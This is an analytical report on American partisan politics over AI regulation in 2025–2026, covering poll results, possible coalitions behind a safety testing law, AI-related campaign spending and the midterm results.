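The policies used against COVID-19 are a likelier cause of the partisan split than an old party quarrel over public health, which had been a fairly neutral field. Business closures and mask rules affected nearly everyone's daily life, and governors and the president argued over them in an election year. Leaders also defined the problem differently, with some talking about infections and others about lost income and freedom. Early in the pandemic, Republican voters became more worried when their own leaders did, which is encouraging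 in one respect.

Children's online safety has stayed more bipartisan. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3. The bill would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as the promotion of eating disorders. Its lead sponsors were Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. One Democrat and two Republicans voted against it.

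Some liberal groups feared that Republican state attorneys general would use the bill against websites for gay and transgender teenagers. Several withdrew their opposition after the sponsors narrowed the attorneys general's powers. Some House Republicans objected that the bill would restrict speech, and the House never voted on it. In late 2025, House Republicans wrote a weaker version that would override state laws, and Democrats objected. The parties can still disagree over how to address a shared concern, and that concern has not been enough to produce a law.

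The issue has stayed more bipartisan than climate change, partly because its best-known advocates come from both parties and include parents whose children died. They also share an opponent in a few large companies. The Senate bill was hard regulation of private firms, the kind that split Colorado's legislators, yet nearly every Republican senator voted for it. Rules for the largest AI developers would also apply to only a few large companies. But voters already see a child's death as a harm, whereas the worst dangers from AI have not happened.

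### The triggers in AI politics

Trump has tried to tie AI to older partisan fights. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on September 14 he grouped warnings about AI with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Blaming Democrats recasts a new technical danger, on which neither party has a traditional position, as one more Democratic accusation. The charge is also inaccurate, since the loudest warnings that week came from the heads of AI companies. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) lists Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those asking for more government oversight.

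Company executives who warn about AI are less likely than Democratic politicians to provoke the reaction that Gore did. But many Republicans in Congress trusted AI while distrusting the biggest companies that make it, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), and some dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Sacks has described the people behind such warnings as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Academics, who helped to win over Colorado Republicans in 2022, have been less prominent.

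Democratic politicians are becoming more visible on AI oversight. In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a long Democratic campaign could do more to turn Republican voters against AI oversight than Trump's opposition does. Democrats have a motive to run one because the issue favors them.

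Members of Congress already divide over how heavily to regulate AI. In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Republican congressman Troy Downing said he wanted "a more permissive environment in regulation" and that Democrats preferred a heavier hand. Another Republican, Vince Fong, said more regulation would stifle innovation. Neither denied in these remarks that AI is risky. Voters are less sharply divided. Fox News's May poll found only a small party gap on putting the public interest before innovation. But according to Balara, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while most Republicans opposed this.

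Republican leaders have not united behind Trump on AI. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). ABC News described Trump as breaking with many of his party's midterm candidates on technology. In 2025, after 17 Republican governors had opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill (Cobb County Courier, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

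Agreement against a moratorium doesn't extend to a particular law, though, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus on one. The voluntary audits in the September Accord resemble the notice rules that both parties accepted in Illinois. A bill to make the audits compulsory would test whether the parties really agree. Mixed Republican messages aren't much protection against a partisan split either, since Republican messages on climate change were also mixed while the party's voters were growing more skeptical.

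### Companies and rules

Opinion of AI companies has become more partisan. In the Harris Poll, the gap between the parties' scores widened for OpenAI and, Axios reported, for Nvidia, Meta and X. Pew's surveys show a similar change. As far as repeated surveys can show, opinion of regulation hasn't become more partisan. One such survey, reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covered about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023.

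| Survey and answer counted | Earlier: Rep. / Dem. | Later: Rep. / Dem. | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 60% / 59% (2024) | 53% / 65% (2026) | 1 to 12 points |
| Pew: little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 70% / 54% (2024) | 61% / 74% (2026) | 16 to 13 points, reversed |
| Annenberg: government has done too little | 53% / 77% (spring 2026) | 58% / 80% (summer 2026) | 24 to 22 points |
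| Hatz and colleagues: government should regulate AI | 43% / 75% (2022) | 68% / 84% (2023) | 32 to 16 points |

Confidence in government clearly depends on who is president, and opinion of AI companies may too, since several of their leaders have become close to Trump. Anthropic is an exception. It angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its score in the poll barely differed by party. It ranked 15th of the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

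People can change their opinion of a company without changing their opinion of rules for it. A Republican may admire OpenAI as an American success and still want someone to test its models, just as people who like an airline expect inspectors to check its planes. A Democrat may distrust OpenAI and also not trust the Trump administration to supervise it. But the two opinions are related. If Aghion and colleagues are right about distrust, Republicans' growing confidence in AI companies should eventually weaken their demand for rules.

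Voters are least divided by party over specific safeguards. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports results by party from a survey that appears to be the AI Policy Institute's June poll. Support for an off switch was only five points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and support for required safety tests was equal. The survey took place three months before the hoax remarks.

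The partisan gap in how strongly people worry is a worse sign. In YouGov's September poll, the parties were 24 points apart on whether the risks of AI were very serious. That is already wider than the 14-point gap in strong worry about climate change in 2000, though the questions differ. The German study by Cremaschi and colleagues found that politics shaped views of regulation more among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity, so growing alarm could divide the parties further.

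The surveys on regulation also cover too little time to show whether the parties are moving apart. The party gap on climate widened by about two points a year between 2000 and 2017. At that pace, the gap on AI would have grown by less than a point between Annenberg's spring and summer interviews, far too little for a survey of 1,300 people to detect.

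## Which coalitions could form behind AI safety policy

A law requiring outside tests of AI models will need Republican votes, even though Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, who had held 53 of the 100. Democrats and their allies will have at least 54 seats if they lost none of their own, but most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

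A coalition is a set of groups that back the same policy, often for different reasons. People also use the word for a majority in a poll, but those people aren't organized, so nobody can bargain on their behalf. An alliance of organizations can agree on the text of a bill, buy advertisements and bring witnesses to a hearing, but only a legislature can make the bill law, and the legislators who vote for it may agree on nothing else. Large majorities of Americans have told pollsters for years that every gun buyer should pass a background check, but Congress still hasn't required it.

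### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how groups with different motives come to support the same rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he pointed to laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because they had no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to reward those who did, so the two groups never had to meet.

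Groups with money at stake usually care more about a rule's details than the public does. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators required smoke-cleaning equipment at new coal plants, even those that burned low-sulfur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that this requirement pleased both environmentalists, who wanted strict rules, and eastern mining interests, whose high-sulfur coal would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal. In their view, a simple limit on emissions would have cut pollution more cheaply.

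Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the obvious candidate for the bootlegger's role in AI. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), it gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, a network that supports candidates who favor binding rules for leading developers. Opponents say that such rules protect established companies. A hypothetical $5 million required test, for example, would barely affect Anthropic but might close a start-up. Yet OpenAI is as established as Anthropic, and its president, Greg Brockman, is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation. He would have little reason to fund a campaign against testing rules if they plainly favored the largest companies.

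Yandle's idea also applies to opponents of regulation. A light national rulebook that overrides state laws would save AI companies money, and people who sincerely fear losing to China give it a respectable justification.

Anthropic's motives matter less to a skeptic than its influence on the text of a bill. If a testing law exempted small developers and had outsiders design the tests, Anthropic would gain little over its rivals by supporting it.

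### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 Republican senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's main budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, said the moratorium would upend her state's existing AI laws, and her opposition defeated it, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Attorneys general and state legislators from both parties had also publicly opposed it, the Cobb County Courier reported. On July 1 the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

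That margin makes the coalition look larger than it was. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Once Cruz's side had lost, Republicans had no reason to go on record for an unpopular provision. The senators also only had to agree that states should keep their powers for now, so a Republican who wanted no new AI laws could vote the same way as a Democrat who wanted strict ones.

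Blackburn objected on the grounds that states had to be able to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation", and she later released a large federal bill. Its title, which spells out TRUMP AMERICA AI, includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Although she did more than any other senator to save the state laws, she was apparently willing to replace them with a federal law she thought strong enough.

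Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed again. Trump's executive order followed in December. After a reminder of the order, 57% of voters in a January poll for Tech Oversight (2026) said states should be able to pass AI laws, 24% said states should be prohibited from doing so, and 18% weren't sure. The wording slightly favored the states, because it set their "local needs and concerns" against companies' dislike of "a patchwork of regulations".

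### Family conservatives, parents and state officials

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group concerned with marriage and children, has published several surveys of voters' views on AI law. It campaigns against preemption, so its wording deserves a close look. Toscano and Stone report that in three 2025 surveys, each with 1,000 to 2,000 respondents, voters opposed preemption by about three to one and supported AI safeguards by about nine to one. The safeguard questions covered a ban on sexual chatbots for minors, a right for families to sue when an AI product harms a child, and whether Congress should put child safety ahead of helping the industry. Few respondents would want to defend sexual chatbots, so the nine-to-one margin shows little about support for AI rules in general.

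The institute's January 2026 survey is more useful because it asked about other harms as well. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and majorities of Trump-aligned and Harris-aligned voters supported regulating AI companies. Toscano and Stone then described five cases and asked whether the company should face major fines or penalties:

| What the AI system did | Favor major fines or penalties |
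|---|---|
| Persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student wrong study help | 43% |

Voters were as willing to punish a company for a rogue AI system as for a teenager's death. People who worry about their children and people who worry about catastrophe could therefore support the same liability bill. Respondents in the conservative states the institute studied in depth were often more supportive than the national average, especially in the cases of the teenager, the power plant and the terrorist.

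In another experiment, Toscano and Stone asked each person whether a particular stance would make them more or less likely to support a House candidate in their district. They randomly assigned the candidate's party and one of three stances: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers.

Support for liability helped candidates of both parties with their own voters. Support for limiting state laws had little effect on Republican voters nationally. But in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-aligned voters reacted very badly to Republican candidates who took that stance, while those in strongly Democratic states reacted favorably. Michigan, a swing state, doesn't fit this pattern, because its Republicans were among the most hostile to limiting state laws.

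People are poor judges of what would change their own votes, and Toscano and Stone advise treating the reported shifts with caution. Random assignment makes the comparison between stances sound, but it doesn't make the size of the reported shifts a reliable estimate of how actual votes would change. A Republican in a safe seat has little to fear from a general election anyway. He would be at risk in a primary, where an opponent could attack him for siding with technology companies against his own state.

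Parents' groups want much the same things as family conservatives, and they have unusually persuasive witnesses. One father told the institute that a chatbot had convinced his daughter to hate her family. Among registered voters with children at home, 39% worried about how technology is changing childhood and 38% about what AI means for their children's job prospects, compared with 21% who worried about climate change. Parents would probably reject any federal deal that canceled state child-safety laws. They have less reason to care about laboratories testing whether their next models could help with biological weapons, but such tests don't conflict with what they want.

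Some Republican governors share these aims and add others. The Daily Herald reported that Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Senator Josh Hawley were among the Republicans who feared that rapid AI growth could undermine the party's populist appeal. Some in that group wanted protection against job losses, safeguards for teenagers who use chatbots, and limits on data centers' effect on electricity bills, but the list did not include safety tests for advanced models.

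Unlike pollsters and advocacy groups, state officials can pass laws, and they don't have to wait for Congress. They don't always succeed. DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights," but it failed in a legislature that his own party controls. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced an AI safety bill with transparency requirements. The Trump administration told state Republicans that it categorically opposed the bill, and Fiefia complained about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" interfering in local matters. National polls suggest that the public was on both men's side, but the White House had influence over the few legislators who would decide.

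The White House may also have lost some support by intervening. POLITICO reported that the intervention annoyed people within the MAGA movement, some of whom blamed Sacks for a friendly attitude to Big Tech.

### Populists on the right and left

Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, told Axios that the "broligarchs" of the technology industry "actually unite the populist left and right" (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Right-wing populists are mainly concerned about work. According to The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, their coalition wants to protect jobs and rebuild American manufacturing, and Bannon thinks fear of losing jobs to AI is costing Trump support among young people.

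These populists are more willing than other conservatives to restrict the companies directly. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for evaluation. Hawley also joined the Democrat Dick Durbin on a bill to let people sue AI companies under product liability law. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety organization, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

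Ordinary MAGA voters are less hostile to AI than Bannon is. In POLITICO's May 2026 poll, 42% of 2024 Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 51% of those who don't. Hawley and Bannon bring the coalition energy and attention, but polls suggest that the Trump voters most open to their argument are those least attached to MAGA.

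Only 13% of all Trump voters in the poll wanted the government to stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles that companies would work out in detail, though these two options involve very different amounts of oversight. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, accepted that Republicans were not convinced by the case for no regulation, but said that Americans "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down".

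Unions and the left want job protection and limits on the industry's political power. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, 76% of voters wanted to require employers to report layoffs caused by AI, so at least one labor demand has broad appeal. Gage reports that the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors back Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that campaigns against candidates with ties to AI money. Unions can supply organizers and campaign money, mostly for Democrats. They would reject, or at least see little reason to work for, a bill that protected the public from rogue systems but let employers replace staff without restriction.

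The left also disagrees with the center of the Democratic Party. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building AI data centers, which Democratic senator Mark Warner called "idiocy", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). In January, 11 advocacy groups complained to House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries that the leaders of his new commission on AI policy had deep ties to Big Tech, Axios reported. That commission became much more important when Democrats won the House.

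### National security and the race with China

National-security conservatives want to keep dangerous abilities away from America's enemies. In the ARI poll, 43% of Republican voters were very concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI, and 40% were somewhat concerned. Such voters have reason to support export controls on advanced chips and testing for weapons risks, but they would oppose a pause that bound only the United States. They can give a testing bill credibility with Republicans who would ignore a warning about bias or lost jobs.

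Mike Rogers, a former House Intelligence Committee chairman and the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, went further than most of them. ABC News reported that he called for a "national security framework" and for slower AI development so the government could catch up.

The same concern about China also produces the strongest opposition. Cruz described AI as a race with China as early as 2016 (Roll Call, 2026), and he now chairs the Senate committee that most AI legislation has to pass through, at least until Democrats take over in January. Some opponents would accept quick tests, or a national law that replaces fifty sets of state rules. They reject anything they think would slow American companies while Chinese companies carry on.

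In POLITICO's poll, 54% of Trump voters outside the MAGA movement would prioritize making AI safe and well regulated even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters were evenly divided, with 42% for safety and 42% for beating China even if that meant fewer safeguards. A coalition that needs a majority of Trump voters therefore can't look indifferent to China. Export controls help because they slow China rather than the United States, and some Democrats want them too. In Texas, the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico made tighter controls on AI chips part of his platform.

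### Opponents of data centers

Of the groups that could join the coalition, local opponents of data centers have been the most successful, but their aims have the least to do with AI safety. On election day in 2026, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Gage counted almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. Residents of Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, and Perry, Ohio, set conditions on large operators that seek tax breaks, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

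Those 41 places are not a representative sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when residents are already angry about a project. But national polls also show broad opposition, for reasons that go well beyond AI. People who opposed a local data center told UMass Poll they worried about water and other natural resources, disruption and land use, and electricity bills. General distrust of AI and its makers was another common reason, and the only one that could easily carry over to support for testing models.

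Republican opposition to data centers varies by poll. In a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, most Republicans opposed new centers in their area, as did 53% of independents and 69% of Democrats. Only 14% of all adults were in favor. In a July POLITICO poll, only 33% of Trump voters objected to a center within three miles of home, compared with 53% of Harris voters (Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*). In Pennsylvania in August, just over half of Republicans favored building data centers in the United States as a whole, while six in ten of all likely voters were opposed, according to The Inquirer (2026).

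Republicans may find a national building program easier to accept than a building site next door, but answers to the three-mile question show that distance can't explain all of the difference. The polls also show different trends. Long and Blaeser (2026) reported in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that opinion had become more polarized over six months. In Annenberg's surveys, Republican opposition grew slightly faster than opposition among all adults.

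Activists have already crossed party lines on data centers. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) described how people with ties to the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement that reshaped the Republican Party after 2009, opposed Trump's circle on the issue. In New York, Democratic governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order for a moratorium, and a White House official accused Democrats of wanting to "stifle innovation" and weaken the country against China.

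According to *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026), the Democrat Gina Hinojosa unseated Texas Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. Abbott lost even though he had also criticized the data center companies. In Michigan, the Republican candidate, Rogers, lost after calling for a one-year moratorium on new construction. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had argued that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted anyway. Breaking with Trump over data centers evidently didn't protect Rogers from Trump's unpopularity, perhaps because voters didn't notice the break or cared more about other things.

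In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted sponsored a bill to make data centers pay for their electricity use, but as lieutenant governor he had recruited the centers and given them tax breaks. Sherrod Brown called him "the face of data centers" and beat him. The movement against data centers can deliver votes and stop particular projects, but stopping a project doesn't get AI models tested.

### Safety groups, companies and campaign money

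AI-safety groups want binding rules for the most capable systems. They can supply technical knowledge, draft legislation and, since 2026, large sums of money. But they disagree about what to ask for. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, described a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing their systems or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. The second approach makes Anthropic an ally, while supporters of the first want it to stop along with the other developers.

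AI companies that ask for regulation want rules that bind their competitors as well. Anthropic supports chip export controls, and in 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws. These companies would probably resist open-ended liability, since they would have to pay. OpenAI's position is harder to read, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for more government oversight in September while Brockman was funding Leading the Future. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

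Both sides of the industry spent through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage put the total for AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the side that wants light regulation and $44.4 million from the side that wants safeguards. Stan, using a different tracker, reported $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The table uses Gage's account of the three main groups.

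| Group | Main backers | Aim | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | One light national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for leading developers, with champions in both parties | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
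| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI money a liability for candidates | All 11 campaigns against candidates succeeded |

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network still had more than $20 million after the election and says it is preparing for 2028. Legislators can fear a network with a losing record if they expect it to spend again. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argued that cryptocurrency committees owe much of their power to that kind of fear, and that the fear has weakened. Those committees spent about $170 million in the same election, often on candidates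 who were going to win anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result.

In late October, before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI committees were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash.

### How much did AI affect the midterms?

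The candidates' party labels predict these results better than their views on AI. Gage names nine candidates whom Public First supported in the general election. All four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, although the network had chosen the Republicans because they were open to AI safeguards. The one Republican who won was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and cryptocurrency committees had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

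The 11 successful campaigns by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are also weaker evidence than they look. They targeted only ten people, because both committees opposed Husted, and nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats. A committee that attacks vulnerable members of the losing party will have a good record whatever its advertisements are about. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but a single race is weak evidence.

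In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks noted that more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, and concluded that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear. The poll listed AI as an option, and hardly any voters name it unprompted as the country's most important problem. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed more of the Democrats' success to data centers. That is plausible in Texas and Ohio, where Democrats made data centers a central theme, but they also won in places where they did not.

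Heavy spending on a race may not change whether the winner supports AI rules. In the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and wants rules.

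Public First wanted champions in both parties, but the election removed most of the Republicans it had invested in, which is the worst news for anyone trying to build a coalition with regulation skeptics. According to Merchant, Democratic candidates in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races also ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Merkley and Stecula argue that this kind of Democratic prominence turned Republicans against climate science.

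### Which policies the members share

The table shows where the possible coalition members stand on five policies. "Want" means prominent people or groups among them have called for the policy, and "accept" means only that it fits their aims or removes no benefit they care about. A dash means they have no obvious reason to take a side.

| Possible member | Required testing | Liability | State authority | Chip export controls | Pause on advanced AI |
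|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and family conservatives | Accept | Want | Want | – | – |
| Parents' groups | Accept | Want | Want | – | – |
| Defenders of state authority | Accept | Accept | Want | – | – |
| Populist right | Want | Want | Want | Accept | Some want |
| National-security conservatives | Want | – | – | Want | Oppose |
| Unions and the left | Accept | Want | Want | Accept | Some want |
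| Local opponents of data centers | – | – | Want | – | Construction only |
| AI-safety groups | Want | Accept | Accept | Want | Some want |
| AI companies that ask for rules | Want | Resist | Accept for now | Want | Only if it binds rivals |

Eight of the nine members want or accept required testing, and the same number want or accept state authority. Six want or accept liability, and five want or accept export controls. No member fully supports a pause, and the national-security conservatives would leave the coalition over it.

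State authority and testing have equally broad support among coalition members, but six members actively want states to keep their power to make AI laws, while only four actively want testing. Those four are the populist right, national-security conservatives, AI-safety groups and some AI companies. Few of them have large local organizations or many voters who think about the subject. The members who can bring many people to a hearing, such as parents and data center opponents, care most about other issues.

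The easiest coalition to assemble is a defensive one, like the 99 senators who voted in 2025 to keep Congress from overriding state AI laws. Such a coalition can protect state laws, but no model gets tested unless the states do it themselves. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, made a similar criticism of the midterm results. He wrote that Democrats had won a mandate against data centers, billionaires' influence and the AI industry's promise to take people's jobs, without agreement on what to do instead.

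He compared this with social media, which both parties wanted to regulate after 2016. Congress held angry hearings for about four years and still hasn't passed a comprehensive privacy law. Juries and state attorneys general got more done. The attorneys general won a settlement from Meta worth roughly $17 billion, along with some of the time limits and notification curfews for teenagers that Congress had never passed. The tools that worked, liability and state authority, are also the ones that family conservatives and parents' groups want most for AI.

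But liability is a weak safeguard against the catastrophes that worry AI-safety groups. Congress or a state could require tests before a model's release, but a state would face opposition from a well-funded industry and perhaps, as Utah did, from the White House.

### The price of a national law

A federal testing law would probably bring the coalition's two most widely shared policies into conflict, because AI companies and Republican leaders would want it to preempt state laws in return for their support, while most of the coalition's members want to keep state powers. Voters' answers to polls leave room for a compromise. In POLITICO's poll, 59% of Trump voters thought the federal government should set the rules on AI, and 24% would leave them to the states. Yet 62% of voters in the Institute for Family Studies survey wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. These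 answers are compatible if people want Washington to take the lead without forbidding states from acting.

One version of that compromise would give the federal government sole charge of testing the most advanced models and leave states free to legislate on children, jobs, liability and data centers. Parents and family conservatives would lose nothing they have asked for. AI companies would have one testing regime instead of several. Leading the Future would object, because it wants a light national law that overrides those state laws too. Defenders of state authority might also object, because the compromise could rule out laws like Fiefia's AI safety bill in Utah.

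Newton reported that Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, predicted that a bill regulating the most advanced models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. With 54 Democratic votes, such a bill would need six Republicans in the Senate. Hawley already sponsors one testing bill. John Thune and Kevin Cramer have spoken in favor of some safeguards or against Trump's position, but neither has committed to a particular law. Tillis, who contradicted Trump most directly, did not run for reelection.

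The remaining Republican senators come mostly from safe conservative states, where Trump voters in Toscano and Stone's experiment reacted worst to Republicans who supported preemption. A testing bill that left most state laws in place would be easier for those senators to defend at home than one that overrode them.

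## How durable the support is

Senators who won in November 2026 won't face voters again until 2032, so current polls give them little reason to back an AI testing law unless public support will last. Support is durable if it survives counterarguments and costs, outlasts the news that raised it, and continues after a law passes. Support can be durable in one of these ways but not another. Americans' support for stricter gun laws, for example, has lasted through decades of argument, but it jumps after mass shootings and then falls back.

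### After hearing both sides

The University of Maryland survey is the best evidence on whether support holds up against counterarguments. From July 30 to August 7, 2025, its researchers briefed 1,202 adults on AI, then had them rate arguments for and against most of the proposals before deciding whether to support them. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text to make sure it presented the strongest arguments.

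The first proposal in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would test each new program, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, ending with one against.

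Republicans found the case against testing more convincing than Democrats did. The five opposing arguments each convinced 65% to 73% of Republicans, compared with 54% to 69% of Democrats. Republicans were most convinced by the argument that testing would give federal bureaucrats too much power over AI, at 73%. Yet 84% of Republicans then favored the proposal, so at least 57% of Republicans found that argument convincing and still supported testing.

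| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Rep. 2025 | Ind. 2025 | Dem. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making AI before use | 81% | 79% | 84% | 63% | 81% |
| Audit decision-making AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 82% | 65% | 78% |
| Make companies disclose training data on request | 72% | 74% | 77% | 61% | 76% |
| Label deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 83% | 65% | 81% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 83% | 75% | 78% |
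| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 75% | – | 77% |

Only the weapons treaty lost much support after 2024, and some of that drop may come from a change of sample. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the earlier survey by the Program for Public Consultation, covered registered voters, while the 2025 survey covered all adults. Unregistered adults are more likely to be independents, who were the least supportive group in 2025 and had heard the least about AI.

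The high Republican figures should be discounted somewhat. Republicans rated the arguments on both sides highly, which may mean that they were open-minded or that many people in paid online panels tend to agree with whatever they read. Some of the support was also lukewarm. Although 84% of Republicans supported the testing proposal, only 76% rated it above 5 on a scale where 5 meant "just tolerable", so at least eight percentage points of the support came from people who found it tolerable at best. Support for testing was 74% in the reddest quarter of the country and 85% in the bluest, and red states elect most of the Republican senators whose votes a bill would need.

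The survey also left out the things that make real policy fights partisan. Its footnotes compare the testing proposal to the European Union's AI Act and a bill by Democratic senator Ron Wyden, but the description of the proposal named neither. The tests covered lawfulness, data security and bias, but not weapons or loss of control. A test for bias is the kind of provision that lost Republican votes in the state legislatures.

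### The price of losing to China

None of the arguments against the domestic proposals mentioned China, although losing ground to China is the objection that opponents in Washington raise most. Politicians of both parties raise it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell talking about beating China at the same hearing, and concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation.

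In April 2026 Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and America's lead over China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority chose stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it, even if it meant losing that lead. In March 2025 the firm had found majorities in every party for stricter rules, even if they made American companies less competitive. Swartz's claim about Republican support is weaker in 2026 than in 2025, which could mean that their support has softened, though the two questions were not identical.

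A forced choice like this one distorts opinion in several ways, most obviously by making people give up something they want. The same 2025 survey found that a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China down. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats in a June survey of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. A skeptic who wants both tests and the lead could support export controls or a treaty, but neither is an option in the question.

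The choice also assumes that the United States leads in AI, so "ceding the lead" can't mean much to people who think China is already ahead. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Among Republicans, the figures were 30% and 17%, and a third weren't sure.

The biggest omission is the length of the delay. Safety tests might delay a new model by three weeks or by two years, and a person could sensibly accept the first and reject the second. If a pollster mentions only "falling behind", some respondents will picture a trivial delay and choose safety too easily, and others will picture Chinese domination. It would be better to vary the delay at random, as in a conjoint experiment, and see where Republican support falls below half.

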